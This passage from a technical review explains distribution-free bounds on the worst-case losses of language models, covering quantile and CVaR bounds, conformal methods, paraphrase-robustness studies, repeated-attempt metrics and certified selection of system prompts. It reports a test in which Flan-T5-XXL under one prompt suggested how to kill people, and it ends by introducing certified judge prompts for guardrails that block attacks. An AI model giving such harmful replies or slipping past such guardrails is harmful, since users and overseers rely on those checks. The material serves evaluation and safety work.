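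In one experiment, Snell and colleagues used an image classifier that lists the objects in a photograph. They computed the bounds from 500 examples, with δ = 0.05. Because they also used those examples to choose among 500 settings of the classifier, they divided δ by 500. The table shows the loss each method guaranteed for its chosen setting and the loss on fresh test images, averaged over 1,000 repetitions. "One order statistic" is the bound based on the k-th worst draw, which they extended to the CVaR by bounding 50 separate quantiles.

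| Method | 90% quantile: guaranteed | 90% quantile: on test images | 90% CVaR: guaranteed | 90% CVaR: on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKW | 0.287 | 0.150 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| One order statistic | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.454 | 0.208 |
| Berk–Jones | 0.179 | 0.134 | 0.453 | 0.208 |
| Truncated Berk–Jones | – | – | 0.419 | 0.207 |

The order statistic gives the tightest guarantee for a single quantile. The truncated band is tightest for the CVaR, but its bound is still about twice the loss that occurred.

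Some of this looseness arises because the bounds must hold for every possible distribution. In tests with a single fixed classifier, Snell and colleagues found that the truncated two-sided band was wrong somewhere in about 4% of trials, close to the permitted 5%. The guarantees they derived from it for averages over a range of quantiles were wrong in at most 0.5% of trials, since a band can fail at one point without invalidating the bound on an average.

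### Why a bound on the CVaR needs a cap on the loss

A band never reaches 100%, so it always leaves some share of the distribution above the worst draw, where the losses are unknown. The CVaR includes that share in its average. Snell and colleagues assign it the largest possible loss, which is 1 on the scale used here.

The zero-exceedance rule is enough to show the calculation. Suppose that the worst of 59 draws has a loss of 0.2. With 95% confidence, at most 5% of prompts have a larger loss, and none has a loss above 1. The worst 10% of prompts therefore consist, in the least favourable case, of 5% with a loss of 1 and 5% with a loss of 0.2. The 90% CVaR is at most

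(0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.2) / 0.10 = 0.60

With 299 draws and the same worst loss, at most 1% of prompts can have a loss above 0.2, and the bound falls to 0.28, of which that unseen 1% still contributes 0.10. If the loss had no maximum, that 1% could contribute any amount, and neither calculation would give a bound.

Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that, without some restriction on the distribution, no method can give a useful confidence interval even for a mean. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) explains that a small probability of an extreme value can change the mean a great deal while hardly affecting any finite sample. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), any distribution-free interval for the mean of an unbounded quantity has infinite expected length. An evaluator who scores replies by an open-ended quantity, such as the money a bad answer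 costs, must therefore cap it before using a distribution-free method to bound its mean or CVaR. The k-th worst draw can bound a quantile without a cap.

A band also bounds the mean more loosely than necessary. Romano and Wolf examined an interval for the mean that Anderson built from a band in 1967. For uniformly distributed values, this interval is about 2.4 times as wide as the best attainable interval in large samples, so it needs nearly six times as many draws for the same precision. In an experiment by Snell and colleagues, a method designed for the mean guaranteed an average loss of at most 0.055, while the Berk–Jones band guaranteed at most 0.088. The average loss on test images was 0.048.

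### Promises about the next prompt

All the bounds above concern the distribution of prompts as a whole. Conformal prediction, a family of methods for attaching guarantees to the output of any predictor, instead gives a guarantee about the next prompt. Suppose an evaluator has seen n losses and will see one more. If all n + 1 losses are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the largest, so the next loss is worse than all n seen with probability at most 1/(n + 1). It is worse than the k-th worst of those n with probability at most k/(n + 1).

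By this standard, 19 draws are enough for a 5% limit, compared with 59 under the zero-exceedance rule. The conformal probability is an average over all the samples that evaluators might have drawn, as well as over the next prompt. If losses have no ties, then for about 38% of evaluators who draw 19 prompts, more than 5% of the distribution exceeds their worst draw. For the others the share is lower, and the average across all evaluators is exactly 5%. The zero-exceedance rule limits how many evaluators have a share above 5%. This is usually more relevant to a company that tests its chatbot once and then serves millions of users, because the company relies on a single sample. However, conformal prediction needs only exchangeability, whereas the zero-exceedance derivation assumes independent draws.

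*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from one future prompt to a batch of m. The n observed losses divide the scale into n + 1 gaps, and each future loss falls into one of them. The paper proves that, for independent draws without ties, every way of distributing the m losses over the gaps is equally likely. With m = 1, this gives the conformal result. For larger batches, it implies that the chance that none of the next m losses is worse than the worst of the n observed is n/(n + m). After a test with 299 draws, the chance that the next 10,000 queries produce no worse loss is only about 3%. The worst loss in a test is therefore a poor forecast of the worst loss in use. Even a second test of the same size has a 50% chance of producing a worse one.

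Their method treats each future loss as if it were at the top of its gap, calculates the batch's risk for every possible arrangement (or a random selection of arrangements), and reports a level that the risk stays below in a fraction 1 − δ of them. With 200 observed losses and batches of 500 photographs, the CVaR differed from its target by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.325 for the truncated Berk–Jones band. The new method kept the risk below the target in 95.9% of trials, and the band did so in all of them. Shi and colleagues also tested a method whose guarantee applies only in the limit of large samples. It kept the CVaR below the target in about 84% of trials, which they count as a failure.

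Conformal risk control makes the same sort of promise about the size of the next loss. In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024) consider a system with an adjustable setting where the loss can only fall as the setting becomes more cautious. A chatbot that declines more questions as someone turns up a dial would be an example, if declining costs nothing. The procedure chooses the least cautious setting at which

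(sum of the n observed losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 stands for the next loss at its worst possible value. The expected loss on the next prompt is then at most α. With 99 draws and α = 0.05, the observed average must be no higher than 0.040.

This expectation is again an average over the samples that might have been drawn, so the setting a particular evaluator chooses may have an expected loss above α. To limit the chance of that to δ, an evaluator could use Hoeffding's inequality, which adds √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)) to the average loss measured at a fixed setting. For 99 draws and δ = 0.05, it adds 0.12, so the evaluator could not certify an expected loss of 0.05 even if every measured loss were zero. Tighter inequalities exist, but they also need a margin for an unlucky sample. A limit on the expected loss also does little to limit the tail, since an expected loss of 0.05 is compatible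 with a loss of 1 on one prompt in twenty.

### No bound on the true worst case

None of these methods limits the loss on the worst prompt, and no improved method could. Suppose a procedure takes n losses and returns a number U between 0 and 1 that, for every distribution of losses, is at least the true worst loss with probability at least 1 − δ.

Take any distribution F, for instance one in which every prompt has a loss of 0.1. Replace a tiny share η of it with prompts that have a loss of 1. The true worst loss of the new distribution is 1, so the procedure must return U = 1 with probability at least 1 − δ on samples from it. But a sample of n draws misses all the added prompts with probability (1 − η)ⁿ, and it then looks exactly like a sample from F. Writing P for probabilities under F and P′ for probabilities under the new distribution,

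1 − δ ≤ P′(U = 1) ≤ (1 − η)ⁿ P(U = 1) + 1 − (1 − η)ⁿ

Rearranging gives P(U = 1) ≥ 1 − δ/(1 − η)ⁿ. This holds for every η > 0, so letting η approach zero gives P(U = 1) ≥ 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, the procedure must return the trivial bound of 1 at least 95% of the time, even for a model whose loss is 0.1 on every prompt. An evaluator could give the same guarantee without testing anything, by reporting 1 with probability 95% and 0 otherwise.

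The added prompts raise the mean by at most η, the CVaR at level β by at most η/(1 − β), and the share of prompts above any given loss by at most η. If η is one in a million, all three changes are negligible, but the worst case jumps from 0.1 to 1. *On Local Inference for Functionals of Ill-Posed Inverse Problems* (2026) traces these results back to Bahadur and Savage and credits Pfanzagl (1998) with a general version for any quantity that can jump in this way.

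A search for bad prompts can show that a model is unsafe, but a search that finds none cannot give a distribution-free upper limit on the worst loss. *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) describes the same one-sided limit for quantities such as the number of modes, or peaks, in a distribution. Data can support the claim that a distribution has at least three modes, but not that it has at most three, because further peaks might be too small to show up in the sample.

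Only an added assumption can exclude the hidden prompts. If the universe is a finite list and the evaluator has tried every item, none remain hidden. If every prompt in the universe has a probability of at least 1%, then 299 draws will include any particular prompt, such as the worst one, with 95% confidence. It is hard to see how anyone could justify such a minimum for free-form text written by users.

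### Stopping when the results look settled

All these bounds assume that the evaluator chose n before the first draw. People often keep trying wordings until the lowest score seems to have levelled off. The number of draws then depends on the scores, and (1 − ε)ⁿ is no longer the probability of having missed the tail.

Suppose that slightly more than 5% of prompts have a loss above 0.5 and slightly more than 1% have a loss above 0.9. An evaluator draws 59 prompts. If the worst loss is below 0.5, the evaluator stops and reports that at most 5% of prompts are worse than the worst one drawn. Otherwise the evaluator continues to 299 draws and reports that at most 1% are worse than the worst of those. Either report would be wrong about 5% of the time if the evaluator had committed to it in advance. Under this plan, the final report is wrong about 9% of the time, because the evaluator stops early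 only when the first 59 draws have missed every prompt with a loss above 0.5.

The zero-exceedance rule remains valid at the total number of draws if losses have no ties and the evaluator decides when to stop using only the number of draws since the last new worst loss. This is because the order in which independent losses arrive gives no information about their sizes. If the evaluator also sees the sizes, for example on a plot of scores, the rule offers no protection.

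Repeatedly checking a failure rate causes a similar problem. An evaluator who wants to show that a model fails on at most 5% of prompts could stop after 59 draws with no failures, 93 with one, 124 with two, 153 with three or 181 with four. Each of these is a valid test at 95% confidence on its own. But if the true failure rate is just over 5%, an evaluator who accepts whichever comes first will wrongly approve the model about 12% of the time. With no limit on the number of draws, wrong approval would eventually be almost certain.

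If the evaluator plans only a few checks, they can divide δ among them. Two checks at 2.5% each need 72 draws for a tail mass of 5% and 368 for 1%. To allow stopping at any moment, statisticians use an e-process, which works like the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the odds are fair or unfavourable, so the expected capital is at most 1 whenever the gambler stops, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. For δ = 0.05, the evaluator can reject the hypothesis once the capital reaches 20.

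To test the hypothesis that a model fails on at least 5% of prompts, a gambler can stake all their capital on success at each prompt. The capital is multiplied by 1/0.95 after a success and falls to zero after a failure. It first reaches 20 after 59 successes in a row, the same number of draws that the zero-exceedance rule requires. A more careful gambler could stake half, which multiplies the capital by about 1.026 after each success and by 0.5 after each failure. Reaching 20 then takes 116 draws with no failures, 144 with one and 171 with two, compared with 59, 93 and 124 for tests with fixed sample sizes. In return for the extra draws, the evaluator can check the result after every prompt and stop at any time.

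*CELEUS* (2026) applies e-processes to the average loss of a language model on a large pool of test items. It saves labels by guessing the losses of unchecked items, for example with a smaller model. Each round, it picks an item to check, favouring those where the guess looks unreliable, and calculates

(known losses + guesses for the remaining items) / N + (true loss − guess for the new item) / (N × probability of picking it)

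where N is the size of the pool. Dividing by the probability corrects for the uneven choice of items, so each round's estimate is right on average. For every possible value of the pool's average loss, CELEUS runs a separate gambler who bets against that value, and it keeps the values whose gamblers have not yet reached the rejection level. A final margin covers the fact that the pool is itself a sample. With the 115,700 items in its MMLU pool, that margin is about 0.4 points in each direction.

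In a simulation, intervals from Cer-Eval, an earlier method that regroups the test items as results come in, missed the true average 16.1% of the time when the method stopped, though its stated error rate was 5%. CELEUS's intervals missed it 2.1% of the time. On MMLU, CELEUS needed a median of 3,242 labels to produce an interval 5 points wide, while a standard e-process with uniform sampling needed 8,144. Across three benchmarks, CELEUS needed 54% to 62% fewer labels. It does not reduce the number of model calls, because it runs the tested model on the whole pool in advance.

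CELEUS bounds only averages, but an evaluator could still use it on part of the tail by fixing a threshold in advance and assigning a loss of 1 to every reply worse than the threshold and 0 to the rest. The average loss is then the share of bad replies. An interval 5 points wide is too wide to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 4%, so certifying a low failure rate would take a much narrower interval and many more labels.

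## Experiments that count paraphrases

RobustAlpacaEval, a benchmark of ordinary chatbot requests that Cao and colleagues built in 2024, provides the clearest measured curve of how the minimum score falls as more wordings are tested. Each request has eleven wordings: the original and ten paraphrases that GPT-4 wrote and the researchers checked by hand. GPT-4 Turbo judged the replies, and the score is again the estimated chance that a reply beats one from GPT-4 Turbo, now given in percent.

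The tested models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and six open models. Newer models have long since surpassed them all, so the scores are out of date. For Llama-2-70b-chat, Cao and colleagues took the lowest score in each subset of a request's wordings, averaged these lowest scores over all the subsets, and then averaged the results over all requests.

| Wordings | Lowest score | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|
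| 1 | 29.18 | – |
| 2 | 21.01 | 8.17 |
| 3 | 17.48 | 3.53 |
| 4 | 15.40 | 2.08 |
| 5 | 13.95 | 1.45 |
| 6 | 12.85 | 1.10 |
| 7 | 11.95 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 11.19 | 0.76 |
| 9 | 10.53 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 9.93 | 0.60 |
| 11 | 9.38 | 0.55 |

### Whether eleven wordings are enough

The drops would shrink for any set of scores, so their shrinking doesn't show that the scores "converge quickly", as Cao and colleagues put it. In percentage terms, the decline had hardly slowed: the ninth wording removed 5.9% of the remaining score, the tenth 5.7% and the eleventh 5.5%. Each doubling of the number of wordings, from one to two, two to four and four to eight, cut the lowest score by 27% or 28%. If that continued, 22 wordings would bring it down to about 6.8. The paper doesn't report these percentages, but they can be calculated from its averages.

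The same averages give a rough upper limit on where the curve levels off. If wordings are independent draws, the formula for the effect of one more wording implies that the ratio of each drop to the one before it never decreases. The last ratio is 0.55/0.60, or at least 0.885 after allowing for rounding. Even if every later drop were only 0.885 times the one before it, the later drops would add up to about 4 points, so the curve would end at 5.2 or lower. This calculation treats the published averages as exact, which they are not, but it gives no evidence that the curve had nearly reached the bottom at eleven wordings.

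Eleven wordings would give only a weak guarantee, even if they were independent draws from all the ways users might phrase a request. The zero-exceedance rule would then show, with 95% confidence, that at most 23.8% of wordings do worse than the worst of the eleven. Cao and colleagues did not make this calculation. Each request has its own sample of wordings, so this bound could be wrong for one request in twenty, on average.

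The eleven wordings are not quite independent draws either. All ten paraphrases of a request came from a single reply, and the instructions asked for variety. That might turn up a bad wording sooner than independent draws would, but the rule doesn't cover this case. The original wording also comes from a different source than the paraphrases. Llama-2-7b-chat averaged 25.6 on the original requests and, by subtraction, 18.9 on the paraphrases, so its scores on the two may well have different distributions.

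### How much of the fall is noise

The curve does not separate the effect of wording from chance in the replies and errors by the judge. Even if wording had no effect, the table could look exactly the same. Some of the fall must be the noise bias described earlier, but the published scores don't show how much, and Cao and colleagues give no error bars.

They ranked the eleven wordings of each request by score for every model and measured how well the models' rankings agreed, using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). W averaged 0.238 for all seven models, and for the three Llama models it averaged 0.443, which they call moderate agreement. But even unrelated rankings give an average W of one divided by the number of rankings, which is 0.14 for seven models and 0.33 for three. After correcting for this, the average rank correlation between two models is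 only about 0.11 in the full group and 0.16 among the Llamas.

The correlations are positive, which suggests that some wordings are worse for several models. Cao and colleagues attribute the low agreement to each model having its own worst wordings. Noise would also lower the agreement, and would help explain why they couldn't predict the worst wording in advance. A small network trained on Llama-2-7b-chat's internal states picked the better of two wordings only about half the time. When asked which of two wordings would get the better reply, four models were right 50% to 53% of the time.

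Collecting repeated replies to each wording would show how much of the variation comes from chance rather than from the wording. Faghih and colleagues did this for one small model on TruthfulQA and found that chance accounted for a substantial part of the variation, but not most of it.

### Hundreds of instruction templates

Mizrahi and colleagues tried far more wordings, but they varied only the instruction rather than the whole request. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate templates for 25 tasks by three methods, and people removed the faulty ones. This left an average of 240 templates per task on LMentry, a set of simple language exercises, and 175 on BIG-bench Hard. For another 14 tasks, they used 7 to 12 templates that other researchers had written by hand. They ran 16 open models on 100 examples per template and tested four OpenAI models on a smaller scale.

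The same edit could help one model and hurt another. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in an instruction lowered Flan-T5-large's accuracy by an average of 28 points and raised the larger Flan-T5-XL's by 46. A template that is safe for one model may therefore perform poorly on its successor.

With 240 independent draws, the zero-exceedance rule would limit the share of templates worse than the worst one drawn to 1.2%. Mizrahi and colleagues had enough templates for a useful bound, but they did not propose the minimum as a metric. They suggest the maximum for developers who can choose their template, the average for companies reporting on a new model, and a combined score. The combined score is the maximum multiplied by one minus the gap between the maximum and the average. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7b had a maximum of 0.74 and an average of 0.17, so its combined score is 0.74 × 0.43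 = 0.32.

None of these metrics is very sensitive to rare bad templates. If 10 out of 240 templates dropped from 0.8 to zero, the average would fall by only 3 points and the maximum would not change. About 10% of the generated LMentry templates and 16% of the BIG-bench Hard ones were faulty, but removing them hardly changed how models ranked by maximum or average, so Mizrahi and colleagues conclude that checking templates by hand may be unnecessary. Checking would be essential for a minimum, because a template that garbles the task could easily produce the lowest score.

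### Rewording the questions themselves

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions and tested 34 models on them. On average, a model's answer changed with the wording for 15% to 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark. The share of questions a model answered consistently fell with each added paraphrase and was still falling at the fifth.

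Their study also provides a partial test of exchangeability. All the paraphrases of a question came from one reply, as in RobustAlpacaEval, so later ones might have differed systematically from earlier ones. But adding them in reverse order produced nearly the same curves, and average accuracy was 0.54 on both the first and the fifth paraphrase. On MMLU, however, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original questions than on typical mixtures of wordings, so an evaluator who wants exchangeable wordings should probably leave the original out of the sample.

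Lunardi and colleagues counted distinct answers, whether right or wrong. *Same Question, Different Answers* instead reports the share of questions that a model gets right in every wording. Each GSM8K question had about 8.4 paraphrases on average, and the models used deterministic decoding. MATH-500 has harder, competition-style problems than GSM8K.

| Model | GSM8K: original wording | GSM8K: every wording | MATH-500: original wording | MATH-500: every wording |
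|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 80.6% | 43.4% | 44.8% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 68.8% | 79.2% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 70.0% | 94.4% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-14B with reasoning | 95.5% | 74.2% | 99.3% | 93.4% |

GPT-4.1's average over all GSM8K wordings was 89.7%, so an evaluator who looked only at averages would have seen a drop of about 4 points instead of 24. Stronger models lose less, but even those that solve nearly all the original GSM8K problems lose more than 20 points on that benchmark.

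Faulty paraphrases may explain some of that loss. Human annotators agreed with the automatic equivalence check on 92.4% of a sample of GSM8K pairs. If the other 7.6% were paraphrases that changed the question, and such errors were spread at random, about half of all questions would have at least one faulty paraphrase. One is enough to keep a model from getting every version of a question right. A stricter check with two judge models raised agreement to about 97.7%, which would reduce the share of affected questions to about 16%. The gap between the best and worst wordings remained substantial under that check, so faulty paraphrases are unlikely to explain all of it.

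Success on all nine wordings of a question is also weak evidence that the model will succeed on a tenth. If the nine were independent draws, nine successes would show with 95% confidence only that the model fails on at most 28% of that question's wordings.

### Newer models

For recent models, the published drops from paraphrasing are mostly small, but they are drops in average scores. Romanou and colleagues applied three types of paraphrase (lexical, syntactic and unrestricted) to whole benchmarks. Under the worst of the three, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.4 points and GPT-5 lost 5.7. The larger open models in the study, Qwen-32b and Llama-3.3-70b, lost 0.5 and 0.9 points. These results show no clear trend towards smaller drops, though GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that it may have made the questions easier by standardising their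 language.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) studies how models choose between attending first to a living being or to an object. In a check from October 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each of 285 prompts once, and two other models rejected 23 of the rewrites. On the remaining 262, none of the four tested models showed a statistically reliable shift in how often it put the living being first. This is reassuring about the average, but changes on individual prompts could have cancelled out. One rewrite per prompt is also too few to assess how a model responds to the worst wording of that prompt.

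Results also depend on which model writes the paraphrases. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026) compared answers to templated science questions with answers to paraphrases of them by three models. Answers were most consistent on paraphrases by GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, and models generally scored higher on their own paraphrases than on another model's. A spread measured with one paraphraser may therefore not hold for another, or for human users.

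GPT-OSS 20B, from 2025, is the newest model for which these studies report a worst score per question. It solved 94.0% of the original GSM8K problems and 66.9% in every wording, slightly worse than GPT-4.1. The published figures therefore do not show whether scores vary less across wordings for 2026 models.

Some evaluators instead use paraphrases to find out whether a model knows a fact in any form. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) proposes ParaEval, which rewords the answer options of a multiple-choice question but leaves the question alone. It scores each option by whichever of up to six phrasings is most likely under the model, then picks the option with the highest score. It rewords the wrong options too, so extra phrasings don't automatically favour the right answer. Because each option's score is a maximum over phrasings, a high ParaEval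 score is no evidence that the model will answer correctly in every form.

### Repeating the prompt instead of rewording it

Several benchmarks report the worst result over repeated attempts at the same prompt. The best-known measure is pass^k, which comes from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. It is the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, whereas pass@k is the probability that at least one does. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), GPT-4o completed 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt but only 25% on all eight attempts.

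If a model succeeds on c of n attempts at a task, the estimate of pass^k for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

This is the subset average for the expected minimum, applied to scores of 0 and 1. For example, with six successes in eight attempts, 15 of the 28 pairs consist of two successes, so pass^2 is 0.54. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the formula assumes exchangeable attempts, which requires that earlier attempts not affect later ones. An agent that has cancelled an order cannot cancel it again, so the evaluator has to reset the environment before each attempt.

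Current models still lose a great deal over repeated attempts. These are the results of eight runs on *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of financial auditing:

| Model | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
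| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

If Claude Opus 5.5 had a 69% chance of success on every task, it would succeed eight times in a row only about 5% of the time. It actually does so 44% of the time, because it almost always solves some tasks and rarely solves others. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are nearly equal on a single attempt, but Gemini's successes are concentrated in tasks it solves every time, while Kimi solves no task every time.

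*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tests language models on 507 business tasks, with up to twenty attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra ranks fifth on single attempts, with 58.3%, but second on the estimated chance of twenty successes in a row, with 46.9%. Claude Opus 5 leads on that measure with 47.5%.

For graded answers, the equivalent measure is worst-at-k, the expected lowest score among k replies. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, uses this measure, and *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that it lowers scores there by about a third. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) applied it to ten replies for each of 60 medical cases. At k = 10, the score of MedGPT, a specialised medical model, fell by about a third, and the scores of Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B fell by two thirds.

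These drops come from chance in the replies (and in the scoring, where a model does it), since the wording never changes. Their size also depends on how people reach the model. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 with reasoning had a test–retest reliability of 95.9% on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, through the API, but only 77.5% through the chatbot interface. An evaluator who tries each wording once through a chatbot could easily mistake these chance differences for effects of wording.

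Repeating a prompt doesn't show how a model performs on other wordings of it. If a model succeeds in all of twenty independent attempts, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails at most 13.9% of the time on that exact prompt, but it might still fail every time on a paraphrase. *Same Question, Different Answers* used deterministic decoding, so repeating the original GSM8K questions would have left GPT-4.1's accuracy at or near 94%. Rewording them lowered it to 70%.

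With the same twenty model calls, an evaluator could draw twenty wordings independently and try each one once. If all twenty succeeded, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 13.9% for a user who picks a wording from the same distribution and gets a single reply. This bound accounts for both the choice of wording and the randomness in the model's replies, but the evaluator could not tell which of them caused any failures.

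## Choosing a system prompt with a certified bound on its failures

A company that runs a chatbot can choose the system prompt but cannot control how users phrase their queries. It can write several candidate prompts, test them all on a random sample of user queries, and deploy one whose failures it can bound. The bounds in the section on distribution-free methods apply to each candidate separately, but not automatically to the one that looks best, because the lowest measured failure rate among many prompts is partly due to luck.

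### One test per candidate

Suppose a company wants a system prompt that fails on at most 5% of queries, and all 20 of its candidates fail slightly more often than that. Each has a 4.8% chance of passing the zero-exceedance test, which requires no failures on 59 queries. If the candidates fail on unrelated queries, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes, and the company would then deploy a prompt that misses the target.

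Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, solve this problem with one hypothesis test per candidate. For each of N candidates, the hypothesis is that its risk exceeds the limit α. The evaluator calculates a p-value, which is small when the measured losses would be surprisingly low if the hypothesis were true. If replies either succeed or fail and x of n fail, the p-value is P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ x). For the mean of losses between 0 and 1, they use a more general inequality. The evaluator certifies every candidate with

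p ≤ δ/N

Dividing δ by N is called the Bonferroni correction. Each unsafe candidate passes with probability at most δ/N, and there are at most N of them, so the chance that any unsafe candidate passes is at most δ. This holds even if the candidates tend to fail on the same queries, so the evaluator can test them all on one sample.

With probability 1 − δ, every certified candidate is within the limit. The company can therefore pick any of them, such as the most helpful, and can use the same data to choose. If no candidate is certified, the method returns nothing.

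For 20 candidates and δ = 0.05, each test has a failure probability of 0.0025. The zero-exceedance sample for ε = 5% then rises from 59 queries to ln 0.0025 / ln 0.95, or 117. It rises to 149 for 100 candidates and 194 for 1,000. The number of queries grows slowly, but the company must run every candidate on every query, which takes 2,340 model calls for 20 candidates.

The correction also makes it harder for good prompts to pass. A prompt that fails on 1% of queries has a 55% chance of having no failures in 59 queries, but only a 31% chance in 117. More queries help because the evaluator can allow some failures. With 500 queries, a corrected test allows 11 failures rather than the 16 allowed without the correction, and the same prompt passes more than 99% of the time.

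Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe fixed sequence testing, which avoids the correction. The evaluator puts the candidates in order before seeing the data, tests each at the full δ, and stops at the first one that doesn't pass. An unsafe candidate can be certified only if the first unsafe one passes, which happens with probability at most δ. The sample stays at 59 queries, but a single unlucky result early on rules out every later candidate. The method works best when the evaluator has a good idea which candidates are safest, perhaps from a separate sample.

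### Prompt Risk Control

Zollo and colleagues appear to have been the first to apply such methods to choosing prompts. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Write the candidates. Five instructions combined with five example exchanges, for instance, give 25 candidates.
2. Run every candidate on the same random sample of queries and compute the loss of each reply.
3. Choose a risk measure, a limit α and a failure probability δ, and calculate an upper bound on the risk of each candidate. For the mean they use the Learn then Test bounds, and for quantiles and the CVaR they use the bands from Quantile Risk Control.
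4. Keep the candidates whose upper bound is within the limit.
5. Deploy one of these, chosen by any other measure, such as average helpfulness on the same queries.

The correction depends on the number of pairs of prompts and loss functions. An evaluator who wants to limit both toxicity and factual errors for 20 prompts needs 40 bands, each with a failure probability of δ/40. Each band bounds every quantile at once, so the evaluator can use it to bound several risk measures without a further correction. Replies may be random, as long as the company uses the same sampling settings in deployment as in the test.

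In the main experiment, the chatbot was Flan-T5-XXL, an open 11.3-billion-parameter model from Google. The experiment used 20 candidate system prompts and 3,500 queries from a public dataset of conversations that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants. One model scored the toxicity of each reply and another scored its helpfulness. The requirement was that, with 95% confidence, at least 92.5% of replies have a toxicity of at most 0.05.

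On a separate set of test queries, the prompt with the best average helpfulness exceeded this limit, while the most helpful of the certified prompts stayed within it. At the 92.5th percentile of toxicity, the model's reply under the first prompt suggested how to kill people, while its reply under the certified prompt was a harmless answer about a type of country music bar. The model refused the same dangerous request under the certified prompt.

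This would have been hard to predict from the prompts. Both tell the model that it is a helpful chatbot, and neither mentions toxicity or refusal. One asks it to share wisdom and be friendly, the other to spread positivity and be kind.

With 3,500 queries, correcting for 20 candidates makes the test only slightly stricter. A test of this one quantile could approve a prompt with up to roughly 220 replies above the toxicity limit, compared with roughly 235 for a single candidate. A prompt with a true rate of 7.5% would produce about 262 such replies. The Berk–Jones band that Zollo and colleagues used is somewhat stricter because it bounds all quantiles.

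They also limited how unequally the loss was spread across users. On a task of summarising patients' questions for doctors, they required a Gini coefficient of at most 0.33, where 0 means that every user has the same loss. The prompt that met this limit gave slightly worse summaries on average than the best prompt chosen without it.

### When users' queries differ from the test queries

The guarantee requires test queries drawn from the distribution that the chatbot will face. Sometimes a company has scored replies only to older or different queries, and has a sample of the new queries without scores. Zollo and colleagues extend their method to this situation by assuming covariate shift, which means that only the mix of queries has changed and a given query still leads to the same distribution of losses.

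The idea is to reweight the old queries to resemble the new ones. The correct weight for a query x is

w(x) = (probability density of x among the new queries) / (probability density of x among the old ones)

A query that is three times as common in the new distribution gets a weight of 3. In practice nobody knows these densities, so the method estimates the weights.

1. Train a classifier to tell old queries from new ones, and use its output to calculate an interval for each weight. With probability 1 − δ_w, all the intervals contain the true weights. Take the midpoint of each interval as the estimate.
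2. Keep each old query with probability equal to its estimated weight divided by b, a number at least as large as every estimated weight. The kept queries are then distributed approximately like the new ones.
3. Calculate a confidence band from the losses on the kept queries, as if they were an ordinary sample.
4. Let η be the width of the widest interval. Lower the band by η/(1 − η) everywhere to allow for errors in the weights.

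The final bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ − δ_w.

In their test, Zollo and colleagues used 40,000 old queries from the Anthropic dataset, with toxicity scores for the replies, and 38,961 new, unscored queries that people had written to provoke harmful replies. They bounded the median toxicity of replies to the new queries for one system prompt, chosen beforehand.

| | Median toxicity |
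|---|---|
| Bound from the old queries, with no correction | 0.00078 |
| Corrected bound | 0.01541 |
| Measured on separate hostile queries | 0.00083 |

The uncorrected bound was slightly too low. The corrected bound held but was nearly 19 times the measured value. It is still small in absolute terms and would be enough for a company whose limit on the median was 0.025.

Several steps of the method make the bound loose. The second step keeps only about 1/b of the old queries, so a few very large weights can leave a small sample. The fourth step lowers the band by the same amount everywhere, based on the least certain weight. If η is 0.1, the band drops by 11 percentage points, so bounding the median means bounding at least the 61st percentile of the kept queries. The proof also uses the full width of the interval, although a midpoint can be wrong by at most half that width.

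This looseness matters much more in the tail. The method can bound the 95th percentile only if the drop is less than 5 points, so every weight must be known to within an interval narrower than 0.048. For the 99th percentile, the interval must be narrower than 0.01. The method's success with the median is therefore little evidence that it would give useful bounds on the worst replies.

Reweighting cannot help with a kind of query that is missing from the old data, because the weight for that kind would be infinite. The unscored queries must also be a random sample of what users will send. A company can collect such a sample from its logs, but hostile users may change their approach after the test.

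### Certifying a prompt that blocks attacks

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau et al., 2026) applies the same approach to guardrails, which are filters that block harmful inputs or outputs of an AI system. The guardrail is an ordinary language model, called the judge, instructed by its system prompt to answer "block" or "allow". The risk is the missed-attack rate, the share of attacks the judge allows. The goal is to keep this rate below α while allowing as many harmless cases as possible.

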